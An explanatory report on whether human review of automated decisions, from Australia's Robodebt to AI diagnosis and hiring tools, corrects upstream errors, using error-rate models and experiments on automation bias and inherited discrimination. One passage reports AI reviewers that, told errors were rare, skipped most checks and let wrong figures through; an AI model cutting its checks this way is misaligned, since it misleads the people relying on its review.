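# Does human review of automated decisions cure errors made upstream?

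## What would it mean for human review to cure an earlier error?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or very nearly makes, by applying rules or a statistical model to data. Public bodies and companies use such systems to assess benefit claims, grant credit, sort job applicants and suggest diagnoses. Some of these systems use machine learning, but *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), also counts systems that follow a fixed set of programmed rules. The EDPS oversees how EU institutions handle personal data.

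All of these systems make mistakes, and a common safeguard is to have a person look at the output. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, law enforcement and health care. The reviewer is the person who can approve or change the output. Approving means accepting the output as it stands, and overriding means replacing it with a different decision, which may itself be right or wrong.

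A reviewer may see an automated output before it takes effect, or only after somebody complains. The EDPS considers the earlier point the most consequential, because a person can still step in before the harm. The Social Security Administration's *Interface Operations and Related Issues* (1997), which gives staff instructions for a US benefit, requires them to verify what a computer match has found and warn the recipient before they reduce a payment. But for matches with three other federal agencies, if the incoming data need no further inquiry, the system posts them, sends the notice and adjusts the benefit by itself. A recipient with a wrong figure will then normally have to complain before any person looks at it.

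At either moment, something may have gone wrong before the reviewer opens the file. This is an upstream error, and to cure it is to remove its effect.

### Five kinds of upstream error

The simplest kind of error is wrong data. In 2016 Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, launched an automated system that compared the earnings people had declared with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), an investigation Glenn led as Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes complaints from people who had declared their wages correctly but under another name for the employer, such as "Maccas" for McDonald's, so the system failed to recognise the declaration. Employment dates could also be wrong. A student might work two weeks in each holiday, and the employer might report one unbroken job from the first day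 to the last.

A model can also reach a wrong conclusion from an accurate record. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that suggested cancer treatments, sometimes recommended chemotherapy that did not suit the patient's condition. The EDPS notes that these errors were most worrying for rare cancers and atypical patients, on which the system had too little training.

A wrong rule produces errors even when every record is accurate. Australian social security law tests income fortnight by fortnight, but the tax office normally holds a yearly total. When people had not supplied fortnightly figures, Centrelink's scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, spread the reported income evenly over the period of employment. A student might earn A$5,200 in four fortnights of summer work and nothing in the other twenty-two. If the employer's dates cover the whole year, averaging gives A$200 for every fortnight,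 which is wrong for all of them. The agency had warned of such results in its own guidelines and allowed averaging only as a last resort. A comparable method, income apportionment, assigned earnings to days and fortnights that people had not worked. According to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025), that method ended in 2020, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found it unlawful in 2023. An officer who faithfully applies a rule like this will reproduce the error, however carefully he reads the payslips.

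Upstream errors can also occur in the selection of cases. Centrelink's matching used to produce about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated roughly the 20,000 with the highest risk. From July 2016 the agency released all the remaining files into the automated system. A discrepancy does not prove a debt. From 2007 to 2010, between 17 and 25.5 per cent of discrepancies led to no recovery once staff had contacted the person. Glenn reasonably objected to calling such a figure an error rate, since a flag only marks a case for checking. Selection is an error when a bad criterion makes the system pick out people it has no good reason to suspect or miss people whose cases needed attention. A reviewer can decide every selected case correctly without correcting that error.

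Faulty procedure concerns how the agency reached its decision, so it can affect even a debt whose amount is correct. Centrelink's first letters did not give a telephone number for the team that handled these cases, and some people never received the letters. The system could still add a ten per cent recovery fee on the basis that the person had offered no excuse.

These kinds of error can overlap. When a system mistakes one employer for two because the names differ, a programmer might blame the matching rule, while the officer reviewing the file sees only a false figure. This report counts such a case as wrong data because the reviewer has to deal with the figure.

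### Three senses of cure

People use "cure" for three different results, and much of the disagreement about human review comes from confusing them. The outcome may become right, meaning that the person receives what the law provides on the true facts. The decision may become legally valid because the proper official has reached it by the required steps and for lawful reasons. Or the agency may make the injured person whole by restoring what she lost because of the error.

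A decision can reach the correct outcome and still be unlawful. Under the Privacy Act, as published by the US Department of Justice, a federal agency generally may not stop a benefit based on a computer match until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found and given her time to contest it (thirty days if no other rule sets a period). The Act makes a narrow exception for reliable data about benefit amounts and another for threats to public health or safety. Where neither applies, an agency that skips these steps breaks the law even if the person never qualified for the benefit.

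A decision can also be valid and still have the wrong outcome. Suppose an agency checks a figure with the employer, who repeats his own payroll mistake. The agency sends the notice, but the claimant is in hospital and does not answer. The agency has followed the procedure, and the figure is still false. Glenn's account of administrative decisions allows for this, because in it officials decide on the best information available at the time and can decide again when more arrives.

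Correcting a decision also does not undo the harm done before the correction. The EDPS gives the example of a system that identifies people for arrest and search. A human assessment may lead to a suspect's release, but only after the arrest. A benefit claimant whose payments resume after two months may have borrowed to pay the rent, and back payment of the benefit will not cover the interest. An agency can also compensate someone without correcting its error. It might settle a dispute by refunding a claimant's money and paying compensation, without withdrawing its finding that she was overpaid. She would have recovered her financial losses, but the wrong finding would remain on her record.

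### The double-counted wages

A hypothetical case illustrates these distinctions. A woman earns £900 a month from one job and receives Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for working-age people. She reports her earnings, and her employer reports the same £900 through the payroll, under a different name for the firm. A data-matching system counts the two reports as separate jobs and adds them up to £1,800. In this example, her award would fall to nothing at £1,500, so the system recommends that an officer stop her payments.

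The risk of double counting is real enough that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions covers it in its staff guidance. Under *Real Time Information*, an officer who relies on a claimant's own evidence of her earnings must disregard the payroll data, so that the same earnings do not count twice.

In the first version of the case, the officer reads the recommendation and approves it. The claimant still earns £900, so the decision remains wrong and she loses an award she qualifies for. The EDPS considers a process effectively automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a system produced it.

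Rechecking the sum would not have helped her. The officer could have opened the match and added £900 to £900 himself, but he would have reached £1,800 every time because he would have been using the same false entry. The US Privacy Act requires a different kind of verification, and an officer who reads only the recommendation does none of it. Where relevant, the agency must investigate and confirm the amount of the income, whether the person actually had it for her own use, and the period in which she had it.

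In the second version he asks for her payslips. They show one employer and one payment of £900 a month, and he overrides the recommendation. DWP staff do something similar when a claimant disputes her earnings. They ask for wage slips or bank statements and compare them with the payroll data, including the deductions and pay dates. Before July 2016, Centrelink's compliance officers could also check, by searching the business register or talking to the claimant, as Glenn describes, and find out that she had already declared the income under another employer's name.

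How much the override cures depends on when the officer makes it. If he acts before the payments stop, the outcome is right and she has lost nothing beyond the trouble of finding her payslips. If he acts two months later, after she complains, he corrects the outcome but has not yet compensated her for what she lost in the meantime. The override also cures the error only if he uses the correct figure. Had he misread the payslip as £90, he would still have overridden the match, but he would have paid her too much.

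In the third version, the officer also asks for bank statements, which show savings of £17,000. The UK government's page *Universal Credit money, savings and investments* gives the upper limit as £16,000 and includes an example of a claimant with £17,000 who is not eligible. The officer stops the benefit and records the savings as his reason. This is the result the match recommended, but the savings would justify it without the match, because the double counting did not affect the savings figure. Earnings and savings information also ordinarily comes from different sources. The DWP's factsheet on new powers to check eligibility explains that the department verifies earnings against tax data but relies on claimants to report their own savings.

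If the claimant had savings of £14,500, she would be below the limit, and the published rates would reduce her award by £147.90 a month. The officer would have found a true and relevant fact, but it would justify only a smaller payment, so stopping the benefit would still have been wrong.

Even if she has £17,000 in savings, some of the original error survives. Her file still shows earnings of £1,800 a month, and that false figure could count against her if she spent some of the savings and claimed again. If the letter still gives earnings as the reason for stopping her benefit, she will use her payslips to disprove the figure and still have no benefit, without ever having had the chance to dispute the savings (perhaps the money belongs to her children, whose savings do not count). And although the officer's reason for stopping the benefit is independent of the match, he might never have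 asked for the statements if the match had not wrongly flagged her.

### Approval, override and independent ground

A wrong output is still wrong after a person approves it. In-Mind illustrates this with an imaginary hospital tool called DocBot, whose diagnoses may not become more accurate when a doctor approves them, although patients may trust them more. The doctor's agreement is evidence about the illness only if something other than DocBot's answer led her to agree.

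Approval can therefore help only if the reviewer has an independent ground, meaning a reason he established without relying on the defective output, and that ground would support the decision without the defect. The officer who adds up the duplicated wages again has no independent ground. The officer who finds savings has one, and it supports stopping the benefit if the savings are £17,000 but not if they are £14,500.

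Reviewers can do more than catch errors. In-Mind criticises the AI Act for concentrating on risk and neglecting other things a person can contribute, such as explaining a result or hearing a challenge to it. That seems right, and it may matter a great deal to a claimant who cannot otherwise find out why her money has stopped. Talking to the officer may also bring the duplicate wage to light. But if the officer hears about it and approves the recommendation anyway, she is no better off.

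He might approve it with the payslips in front of him because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated output and to discount evidence against it. His approval is rubber-stamping if he gives it without an examination that could have led to a different decision.

Courts also use the term "harmless error" for a legal error that they leave unremedied because it did not affect the result or prejudice the person. Once the agency knew of the £17,000 in savings, it might argue that double-counting the wages was harmless. It might argue this even if the officer had approved the match without reading it and the savings had come to light only after the claimant sued. The court would then have to decide whether the error mattered, but it could not credit the officer with finding the savings, because he had not looked for them.

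## How many errors does a review step remove?

An agency that decides thousands of cases needs to know whether its reviewers correct more outputs than they spoil. The answer depends on three rates. The upstream error rate, e, is the share of outputs that are already wrong when they reach the reviewer. The detection rate, d, is the share of those wrong outputs that he finds and corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of right outputs that he changes into wrong decisions. Missed errors make up e(1 − d) of all cases and new errors make up (1 − e)f, so the error rate after review is:

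e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review lowers the number of errors only if ed, the share he puts right, exceeds (1 − e)f, the share he spoils.

Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases with an error rate of 5 per cent, and a reviewer checks them with a detection rate of 40 per cent and a false override rate of 2 per cent. The system gets 500 cases wrong. The reviewer corrects 200 of them and misses 300, but also wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the 9,500 correct outputs, which adds 190 new errors. That leaves 490 errors, ten fewer than before the review.

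Suppose the agency improves the system until only 1 per cent of its outputs are wrong, and keeps the same reviewer. He corrects 40 of the 100 errors but spoils 198 of the 9,900 right outputs, so the total rises from 100 to 258. He is as careful as before, but he has fewer wrong outputs to correct and more right ones to spoil. He corrects as many errors as he introduces when e equals f/(d + f), which is about 4.8 per cent here. If the system were wrong in 20 per cent of cases, he would reduce the errors from 2,000 to 1,360.

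A reviewer who is good at the underlying task can still make results worse. In-Mind uses the example of an imaginary DocBot that is right in 90 per cent of cases, checked by doctors who are right in 80 per cent, to ask how often the doctors could tell its good answers from its bad ones. Suppose a doctor's mistakes are unrelated to DocBot's and she always substitutes her own diagnosis. She corrects 80 per cent of its errors but also replaces 20 per cent of its right answers with wrong ones, so the share of wrong diagnoses doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. To reduce the total number of errors while still correcting 80 per cent of DocBot's, she would have to wrongly override less than about 9 per cent of its right answers.

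A claimant or a court often knows only that an officer approved the output. In the first example, the officer approves 9,610 outputs, of which 300 are wrong (assuming he never replaces one wrong answer with another). About 3.1 per cent of approved outputs are therefore wrong, compared with 5 per cent of all outputs before review, so his approval is weak evidence that an output is right. His overrides are much less reliable, since 190 of the 390 are mistakes. In the second example, only 0.6 per cent of approved outputs are wrong, down from 1 per cent before review, even though the agency's errors have more than doubled. All the new errors are among the overrides, so an auditor who sampled only approved files would wrongly conclude that review was reducing errors.

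### Weighing errors by their harm

So far every error has counted the same. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, weight each kind of error separately, so rejecting a good job applicant can count for more or less than hiring a bad one. An agency can likewise give different weights to wrongly denying benefits and wrongly granting them.

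Suppose all 10,000 outputs recommend stopping a payment, and wrongly stopping one does ten times the harm of wrongly continuing one. A wrong output takes money from an eligible person, while a false override keeps paying an ineligible one. With the better system, review raises the number of errors from 100 to 258 but lowers the harm from 1,000 units to 798. Review would be worth having as long as a wrongful stop did at least five times the harm of a wrongful payment.

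Review instead increases harm if the outputs all recommend continuing a payment, because a false override then stops an eligible person's money. With the 5 per cent system, the reviewer removes 200 of the less serious errors but adds 190 of the more serious ones. The number of errors falls by ten, but the harm rises from 500 units to 2,200. At these rates, the agency should have its reviewer check only the recommendations to stop payments.

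### Sensitivity and threshold

An agency that wants to catch more errors might tell its reviewers to be more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, helps predict the result. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, applies the theory to people who monitor AI systems for signs that something has gone wrong. A reviewer overrides an output when his suspicion passes some threshold. Because correct outputs can look suspicious too, a reviewer who lowers his threshold will catch more errors but also override more correct outputs.

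The theory separates this threshold from the reviewer's sensitivity, d′, which is how well he can tell wrong outputs from right ones. (d′ is not the same as the detection rate d.) In the standard model, his suspicion follows one bell curve for right outputs and another of the same width for wrong outputs, and d′ is the distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer who catches 40 per cent of errors and spoils 2 per cent of right outputs has a d′ of about 1.8. The table keeps that sensitivity fixed and changes only his threshold, again for 10,000 cases.

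| Threshold for overriding | Detection rate | False override rate | Errors after review, starting from 500 | Errors after review, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 6.1% | 779 | 643 |
| Middle | 40% | 2.0% | 490 | 258 |
| High | 20% | 0.4% | 439 | 121 |

The most suspicious reviewer corrects three times as many errors as the most reluctant one but leaves the agency with far more errors overall, because he also reverses correct decisions. To reduce both missed errors and wrongful reversals, the agency would have to improve the reviewer's ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones, for instance by giving him better information.

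The two rates also change with the system. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people missed targets more often, and raised fewer false alarms, when the targets were made rarer. A reviewer who moved from the 5 per cent system to the 1 per cent system would therefore probably correct fewer than 40 errors and spoil fewer than 198 right outputs. The figure of 258 is based on his habits staying the same, and may well be too high.

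Some of this decline could be perfectly sensible. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding a defect grows with the minutes spent, and the reviewer stops when another minute costs more than it is likely to save. If a defect takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and a missed one costs ten hours, checking does not pay once fewer than about 0.85 per cent of outputs are wrong. Above that level, a reviewer who knows the true error rate lets through the same 0.85 per cent however good the system is. His detection rate would be 83 per cent for a system with 5 per cent errors and only 15 per cent for one with 1 per cent. The better system saves him time, but just as many errors get past him. (The model leaves out false overrides, since it assumes that repairs always work.)

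The error rate a reviewer expects also affects how many errors it catches. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, so the result may not apply to people. When he told the reviewer that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it skipped most of its checks and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. When it had the true rate, it let none through.

### Adding a second reviewer

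Two reviewers who each miss 60 per cent of errors would together miss only 36 per cent if their misses were unrelated, so 180 of the 500 errors in the first example would remain. But if 300 of the 500 come from figures that look correct in the file, like the double-counted wages, and the other 200 are obvious to anyone, every reviewer would catch the same 200. Each would still have a detection rate of 40 per cent, but the other 300 errors would remain however many reviewers were added.

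The second reviewer may also check less carefully because he knows somebody else is checking. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reviews two aviation studies in which two-person teams noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In other experiments set in a chemical plant, people checked fewer automated decisions when they had a partner, and in one of these the number the pair checked together did not differ significantly from the number checked by a person working alone. An officer who countersigns a colleague's approval has at least as much reason to relax, but the evidence for his case is only indirect because these partners worked at the same time.

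Keeping reviewers apart does not make their mistakes independent. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. They simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately and a second person decides when they disagree. Neither person sees the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person agreed with the AI in 53 per cent of cases. The most likely explanation is that some cases mislead both people and machines.

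Adding a second reviewer can increase the number of errors even when the reviewers are independent. In the first example, 3.1 per cent of the outputs that the first reviewer approves are wrong. A reviewer with these rates creates more errors than they correct when the error rate is below 4.8 per cent. A second reviewer who can override any of the approved outputs therefore corrects another 120 errors but creates 186, raising the total from 490 to 556. Using three independent reviewers, and overriding only when at least two agree, would reduce the total to 335. They would catch slightly fewer errors than one reviewer does, 35 per cent instead of 40, but would almost never change a right output to a wrong one. The labelling experiments found a similar limit on catching errors, as pooling more judgements reduced misses in almost every condition, but not where most individuals were already missing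 the target.

A second check is more useful when it covers cases that the first one leaves out. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments under SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Staff either review only the cases that an AI system flags or also do ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. If the AI found every error it could detect, 21 jurisdictions would reach the study's target by reviewing flagged cases alone and 27 by adding ordinary reviews. With a weaker AI the numbers were 17 and 25, so the combined approach depended less on how well the AI performed. These results come from assumptions rather than observations, and even the stronger AI in the simulation cannot detect some kinds of error.

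### What happens in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so they are a reasonable stand-in for human review. The paper reports each difference in performance as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

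On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. That shortfall was 0.27 for tasks that involved choosing between set options, as most official decisions do. When the AI alone was better than people alone, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's by 0.54. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone, beating people by 0.46.

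Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from the same study, in both of which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so the error rate rose from the AI's 27 per cent to 31 per cent when they were involved. People who classified pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Their involvement reduced the error rate from 27 to 10 per cent, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors. Predicting the effect of review therefore requires some knowledge of the reviewers as well as the upstream error rate. Results also varied widely across the 106 experiments, and laboratory tasks may not resemble the work of a benefits office.

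Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested what happens when people can change a recommendation. In autumn 2021, 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a maths test, using a profile of nine characteristics. Participants received a prediction from a statistical model or from another person. One group had to submit it unchanged, and the other could adjust it. The group that could adjust it was slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles against 17.4 (p = 0.04), but felt more confident in its answers.

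The participants adjusted 63 per cent of the predictions, so they were not rubber-stamping. But they adjusted only 60 per cent of the predictions with the largest errors, against 64 per cent of the rest, and made smaller adjustments to them. This may be because they saw only the information the model had used. If a student does far better than her profile suggests, nothing in the profile will show that the prediction is too low. An officer who can ask for payslips is in a better position, so the experiment is most relevant to reviewers who never look beyond the file.

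Both studies mostly concern older systems, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost all of them new. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, and AI agents searched for and coded the studies, with the researchers checking small samples. The analysis also excludes rule-based aids and simple predictive models, so it offers little evidence about data matching of the kind Centrelink used.

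In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was wrong in an average of about 23 out of every 100 cases. People had reached the right answer themselves in 13 of those and kept it 80 per cent of the time, which corrected about ten of the AI's errors. In another 21 cases the AI was right and the person was wrong, but people accepted the AI's answer only 34 per cent of the time, so they rejected about 14 right answers. If people kept their answer whenever they agreed with the AI, their detection rate was about 45 per cent and their false override rate was about 18 per cent. They would then be right in about 73 cases with advice, compared with 69 without it and 77 for the AI alone. A reviewer with those rates would reduce errors only if the system was wrong in more than about 28 per cent of cases. That threshold would probably be lower in an office where errors were rare and reviewers overrode less.

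Those figures also hold only if reviewers who reject a wrong answer choose the right one, as they must when there are only two options. With more options, a reviewer can notice an error and still fail to correct it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), on 122 low-confidence questions, participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 28.9 per cent of the time.

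These losses are common but not inevitable. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 studies in which people assisted by an algorithm did best in only 16. But in their own online hiring experiment, assisted participants outperformed both unassisted people and the best algorithm alone. The researchers had designed the most successful algorithm on the assumption that people would follow it only when unsure.

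Berger and colleagues' tie-breaking procedure was also more accurate than simply giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points across the ten datasets, but it achieved this by preserving more of the AI's right answers. On the cases the AI got wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate than simply giving advice, so an agency that adopted it would catch fewer upstream errors.

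## Why do reviewers approve wrong outputs?

Automation bias is the usual explanation for why reviewers approve wrong outputs. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea in the 1990s, and the early research concerned aviation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), among others, for the view that people use a system's recommendation as a shortcut instead of looking carefully for information themselves. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explained both automation bias and complacency, the failure to keep watching a system one trusts, by where people direct their attention.

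Automation bias can cause errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when an officer stops a benefit because a data match wrongly shows that the claimant earns too much. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system raised no alert. If the match never flags a claimant whom the agency is underpaying, the officer may never open her file. Telling him to read recommendations more carefully would not help her, because the system made none about her. The experiments below all concern outputs that people saw, so they offer little evidence about omissions.

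### How an output influences the reviewer

Reviewers can approve wrong outputs because the first figure they see influences their later judgement, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the case of the double-counted wages, the officer first reads the system's conclusion that the claimant earns £1,800 a month and her payments should stop. If he had read her payslip first, he would have arrived at £900 himself, and the recommendation would have surprised him. Because he starts with £1,800, he reads the payslip to see whether it rules that figure out. It does not, since she might have a second job and a second payslip.

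A reviewer who finds nothing that contradicts the recommendation may stop looking. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman et al., 2025) borrows an explanation from research on how people code survey answers. People try to save mental effort, and accepting a suggestion takes less effort than working out the answer again. They also expect a system to follow some logic, so they may assume that even an odd figure has a reason.

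Disagreeing with a recommendation also takes more work than agreeing. Reviewers can approve it with one click, but to override it they have to find the right figure and perhaps defend it to a supervisor.

Beck and colleagues tested this last step with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. The company's own table was on the screen. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type in the right one.

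Participants who had to type a correction made fewer corrections and missed more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy did not fall. It was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised their threshold for overriding without changing how well they could tell wrong figures from correct ones. An agency that makes officers justify every override in writing can probably expect fewer wrongful reversals and more missed errors.

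This experiment, like the other main ones in this section, gave participants all the evidence they could use, so it cannot show whether people who trust a system search less for other evidence. An officer, however, has to decide whether to ask for payslips at all, and trust in the match could easily affect that decision.

### How often people follow wrong advice

A reviewer who does not understand a rule will miss violations of it whether or not he trusts machines, so a missed error is not always a sign of automation bias. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82 per cent of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77 per cent of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of the errors that they could not spot without understanding the reporting rules. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know those rules, and only 21 per cent of participants handled it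 correctly. Every participant received suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many of these mistakes people would have made without them.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether reviewers respond differently to the same wrong output when it is attributed to a machine rather than a person. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were right, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, attributed to either an AI or a colleague. The suggestion was too harsh in one version, where the pupil had four right answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient in the other, where she had one right answer and deserved a 2. The teachers then gave their own grade.

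When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave grades that were on average 1.38 points from the fair grade. Those who thought it came from an AI were off by an average of 1.58 points, which is about 14 per cent more, or 22 per cent more after adjusting for differences between the teachers. When the suggestion was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference.

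The label explains only a small part of these errors. Even when a harsh grade was attributed to a colleague, teachers' final grades were off by almost half as much as the suggestion, although they only needed to count the right answers. When the suggested grade was lenient, their grades were 1.8 to 1.9 points from the fair grade under either label. Anchoring on the suggested 5 probably explains much of this. But no group graded without a suggestion, so some of the gap may come from teachers' usual strictness or generosity.

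Goulas and colleagues think teachers took the AI's strictness as a sign of competence. That explanation is uncertain, partly because the teachers rated the AI only after grading, and partly because they rated it less able than a colleague in both versions. The result would still be worrying in a benefits office, because officers who behaved like these teachers would be slowest to correct automated decisions that were too harsh on the claimant.

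*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) compared experts' judgements with and without AI advice. In the study, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimates. They generally did better with the AI. But the study found an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent, counting cases in which an expert had been right alone and then adopted a wrong suggestion. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6 to 11 per cent. Some of the changes in this study may be due to chance, because experts do not always give the same estimate when they see an image again, and nobody repeated the task without the AI.

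Researchers often measure the influence of advice on an estimate by its weight:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 40 per cent, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the AI would give it a weight of 0, and adopting its figure a weight of 1. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own. This can be reasonable, since moving halfway toward sound, independent advice generally is, and people on average move only about 30 per cent of the way. Under time pressure the experts relied on the AI more. They did not follow wrong advice more often, but when they did, they ended up further from the truth.

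Kahn and colleagues found large differences between groups. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

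In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0 per cent of the time, and the cadets 3.9 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets, after adjustment for differences such as age, knowledge of AI and performance in practice rounds. The cadets' training may explain their lower rates, but the comparison cannot establish this because they took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the groups differed in many other ways.

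### When is it a mistake to follow the output?

A reviewer who always follows a system that is right 99 times in 100 will approve one wrong output, but that one error doesn't make the reviewer unreasonable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), in which people made more automation bias errors with constantly accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. Some of the extra errors may have resulted from reasonable trust rather than bias.

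Reliance on an automated output becomes a bias when the reviewer fails to respond properly to evidence against it. Suppose 5 per cent of matches are wrong, and a claimant produces a payslip showing one job at £900. Suppose 90 per cent of claimants with a wrong match could produce such a payslip, as could 3 per cent of those with a right match, who are hiding a second job. The payslip is then thirty times as likely if the match is wrong as if it is right. It shifts the odds from 19 to 1 that the match is right to 30 to 19 that it is wrong, a probability of about 61 per cent. An officer who still approves the match because the system is usually right is showing automation bias.

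If only 1 per cent of matches are wrong, the same payslip raises the probability of an error to 23 per cent. An unbiased officer who only wanted to be right as often as possible could still approve the match, and some honest claimants would lose their money. But if wrongly stopping a payment does ten times the harm of wrongly continuing one, he should continue it whenever the chance of an error is above about 9 per cent, as it is here. He could also telephone the claimant's employer before deciding.

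The Greek teachers are an easier case because they knew which answers were right, so they had no reason to care who had suggested the grade.

The agency employs the officer as a check on the system, but if he always defers to it, he leaves every upstream error in place, even if he reasons perfectly. If deferring gives the most accurate decisions, his review adds nothing to their accuracy, and claimants would be wrong to be reassured by it.

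People can also misjudge how much an output adds to what they already know. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight but treated them as independent of their own information. If the same shadow on a scan leads both a radiologist and an AI to the same conclusion, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

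### A fair AI and a discriminatory one

Discrimination poses an added difficulty for reviewers because they may be prejudiced themselves. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Most of them worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service.

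The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also played a game in which they received a loan, saw the money triple and chose how much to give back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well at each task. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

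In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose between these applicants in 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done at the sums, or how much that applicant had repaid. Of the professionals, 460 decided without an AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one.

The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a separate mark for each characteristic, so participants could see that a man had received two plus signs for being male and a woman two minus signs for being female, and they could have ignored both.

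Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time.

The AI still affected whom participants chose. Without it, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but continued to favour Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

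Participants were generally reluctant to follow the AI, but this did not protect the applicants. To remove the discrimination, they would have had to reject the part of the advice that was based on gender and nationality. Instead, they gave all of the advice a little weight, and because it consistently favoured men, that was enough to change the overall result.

They also had a reason to follow the discriminatory AI. It was correct about 91 per cent of the time in the researchers' tests, compared with about 85 per cent for the fair one, and most participants would have earned significantly more by always following whichever AI they had. In interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. They had been warned that the AI could lead them to discriminate, but not told how to respond, and they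 asked for more guidance on when to override it.

The Commission's EU Policy Lab concluded in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion for reviewers who receive a warning and are then free to choose. It did not test reviewers who were firmly instructed to disregard gender, or who had reason to fear the consequences of not doing so.

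Another hiring experiment found that people carried an AI's bias into their decisions. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen candidates for 16 occupations with simulated AI systems that preferred some racial groups. The University of Washington's own account of the study, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), suggests that participants followed the AI more closely than the European professionals did. It is hard to say why, because the two experiments used different materials and tested different kinds of bias.

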